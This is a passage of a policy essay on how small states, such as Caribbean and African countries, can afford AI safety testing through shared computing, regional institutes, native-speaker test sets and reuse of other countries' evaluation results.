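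The number of prompts affects what the ministry can conclude. If a chatbot gives acceptable answers to 90% of prompts in English and 80% in the local language, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 300 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 300) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is then about 4 to 16 points, so the chatbot is very probably less safe in the local language. With only 50 prompts, the interval would run from about −4 to 24 points, and the ministry could not rule out chance. The calculation treats the two sets of prompts as separate, but they are translations of each other, so the true interval may be somewhat narrower. A few dozen prompts can still reveal serious failures, such as recommending a dangerous dose of medicine, but they are a poor way to measure a difference.

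### Sharing processors

Most of the cost in this example is people's time. Even at five times the English price, the fees for 1,200 short answers would probably be small beside the wages of the writers and graders. A regional pool of GPUs would therefore help little with this kind of test. It would not help at all with closed models, because they run on the developer's computers and testers reach them over the internet.

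A shared computing pool is more useful for testing open-weight models. The largest of these models need expensive hardware, and testing agents takes far more computing power than testing short answers. A pool would also let a health ministry test a system on real patient records without sending the records to a company overseas.

Sharing makes sense because no small state would keep such machines busy. If each of the Caribbean Community's 14 independent states needed them for three weeks a year, one cluster could serve them all in 42 weeks, whereas separate clusters would each sit idle for 49 weeks a year. But after a serious incident, all 14 might want to test the same model in the same week, so they should agree beforehand who goes first. Members also have to pay for electricity, repairs and replacements, which a donor who buys the chips may not cover.

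Small states could instead rent computing power together. Renting is quicker to arrange, and the owner would replace old chips, but the owner or its government could cut off access. The states could also keep a small cluster for sensitive data and rent the rest.

### Sharing people

A regional testing institute would give small states access to specialists, the scarcer resource. Suppose each of the same 14 states can afford two testers. If all 28 work in their own countries, most will learn the same basic skills, and no state will have specialists in hacking, medicine and statistics. If each state instead sends one tester to a joint institute, the institute has 14 people who can specialise, and each government still has someone who knows what to ask and how to use the answer. Salaries would cost about the same.

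An institute of 14 people could not do everything, and critics doubt that even the 36 evaluation staff at the EU's AI Office are enough. The institute would do best to test products that governments in the region plan to buy, maintain test questions in the region's languages, and interpret reports from larger institutes. It could also ask a developer for access on behalf of all its members. The Network already includes the EU's AI Office, so it could in principle admit an institute representing 14 Caribbean states, none of which is likely to get a seat alone.

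One member state has to host such an institute, and it may get more attention than the other members. Haiti's government might reasonably fear that an institute in Barbados or Jamaica would test mainly in English. Members could prevent this by guaranteeing each state a set number of tests a year and publishing how the institute spent its time.

Singapore's regional exercise on data leaks shows that countries can do some of this work without founding a new body. A well-staffed neighbour can start within months, but it largely decides what to test and can stop when its priorities change. Canada has supported a different model in Africa. Its development research agency, IDRC, describes a network of AI research and training laboratories across the continent, including the AI4D African Languages Lab in South Africa. Two of the researchers involved, Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Makerere University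 in Uganda and Vukosi Marivate, who leads the languages lab, now sit on the UN panel.

Secondment, or lending staff to another institution, costs even less to set up. An official from a small state who spends six months at the British or Singaporean institute can learn to read evaluation reports critically and may see unpublished methods. But a ministry with two technical staff loses half its capacity while one is away, and may lose that person for good if the host or a technology company offers a better-paid job. Hosts could pay for a temporary replacement. They could also send one of their own testers to the small state to train several people and see how local clinics or banks use AI, which is probably better for the smallest ministries.

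### Test sets written by native speakers

Translation caused much of the difficulty in the Network's exercises, which is a good reason to write tests in the local language from the start. UNIN says that test sets developed with native speakers let countries assess how systems perform in their own languages and contexts. Native speakers can include dialect, slang and the way people mix languages in ordinary messages, and they know which requests are harmful under local law.

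Companies have little reason to pay for this. dig.watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* summarises a discussion in which panellists argued that private investors favour profitable languages such as English and Mandarin, so governments and charities need to pay for the others. Their main example was the Masakhane African Languages Hub, a community project that started in 2019 without funding and now aims to build AI tools for 50 of the most widely spoken African languages. Volunteers can evidently achieve a lot, but a ministry that relies on a test whenever it buys software needs someone paid to maintain the test.

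Many languages are spoken in more than one country, so countries can share test prompts, which lowers the cost for each. Kenya and Tanzania could share a set in Kiswahili and change only the prompts that depend on national law or local services. If they publish the set, any neighbour can use it, but new models may be trained on it. They could publish half and let a trusted university or regional institute keep the other half private. If a new model does much better on the public half than on the private one, it was probably trained on the public prompts.

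### Reusing another state's results

The cheapest option is to use the results of a test that somebody else has already run, but some results apply to other countries better than others. If the British institute shows that a model can break into a simulated company network, every government should assume that criminals could use it in the same way. If the institute finds that the model refuses to help criminals who write in English, a government in Laos learns little about how the model responds to criminals who write in Lao.

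A ministry should check which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were active and which languages the testers used. It should also ask whether they measured the model's best or ordinary performance, since a low hacking score from ordinary prompts would give false reassurance.

Results are much more useful if they come with the individual questions and answers. A small state could then leave out tasks that do not apply locally and recalculate the score, or repeat part of the test. For example, if the original report gives a score of 80% on 400 questions, a ministry could rerun 40 of them, chosen at random. The standard error of its own score would be about 6 points, so the check would usually reveal an error of 20 points but not one of 5. That is enough to catch a broken grader or the wrong version of a model, with a tenth of the effort of a full rerun.

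### Dependence and duplication

Gill warned in a United Nations press release in July that AI can leave communities "dependent on systems built without them in mind". Similarly, a government that always relies on foreign assessments will mostly get answers to other countries' questions, and its officials will not gain the experience they need to notice mistakes. It could also lose access to those assessments. The American order that made Anthropic switch off two models in June prompted calls in India to speed up work on Indian AI. A foreign institute could stop sharing its reports just as suddenly, or publish less about models from companies that its own government wants to protect.

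It would be wasteful for every state to do all its own testing, and most states could not. If all 14 of these Caribbean states tested the same model for hacking skills, they would mostly duplicate each other's results, and the developer would probably refuse most of their requests for deep access. The money would be better spent on questions that nobody else will answer, such as whether a chatbot understands a Haitian farmer.

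Some duplicate testing is worth funding. Singapore and Korea would not have discovered that their test set-ups were distorting the scores if they had not both run the same scenarios. Two independent institutes are also harder to pressure than one, and a small state that can choose between British and Singaporean results depends less on either. For the most dangerous abilities, testing by two or three capable institutes in different countries would provide most of these benefits, and other institutes could check samples of their work.

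A small state can safely rely on an outside institute's test results if it has at least one person who could have run a simpler version of the test. That person can repeat a sample, ask the institute awkward questions and tell a minister when the result does not apply. Donors who pay only for GPUs or a finished report will not give the state such a person. The Call to Action's appeal for investment will help most if some of the money pays the salaries of local testers, which are less visible than a new computing centre and must be funded every year.
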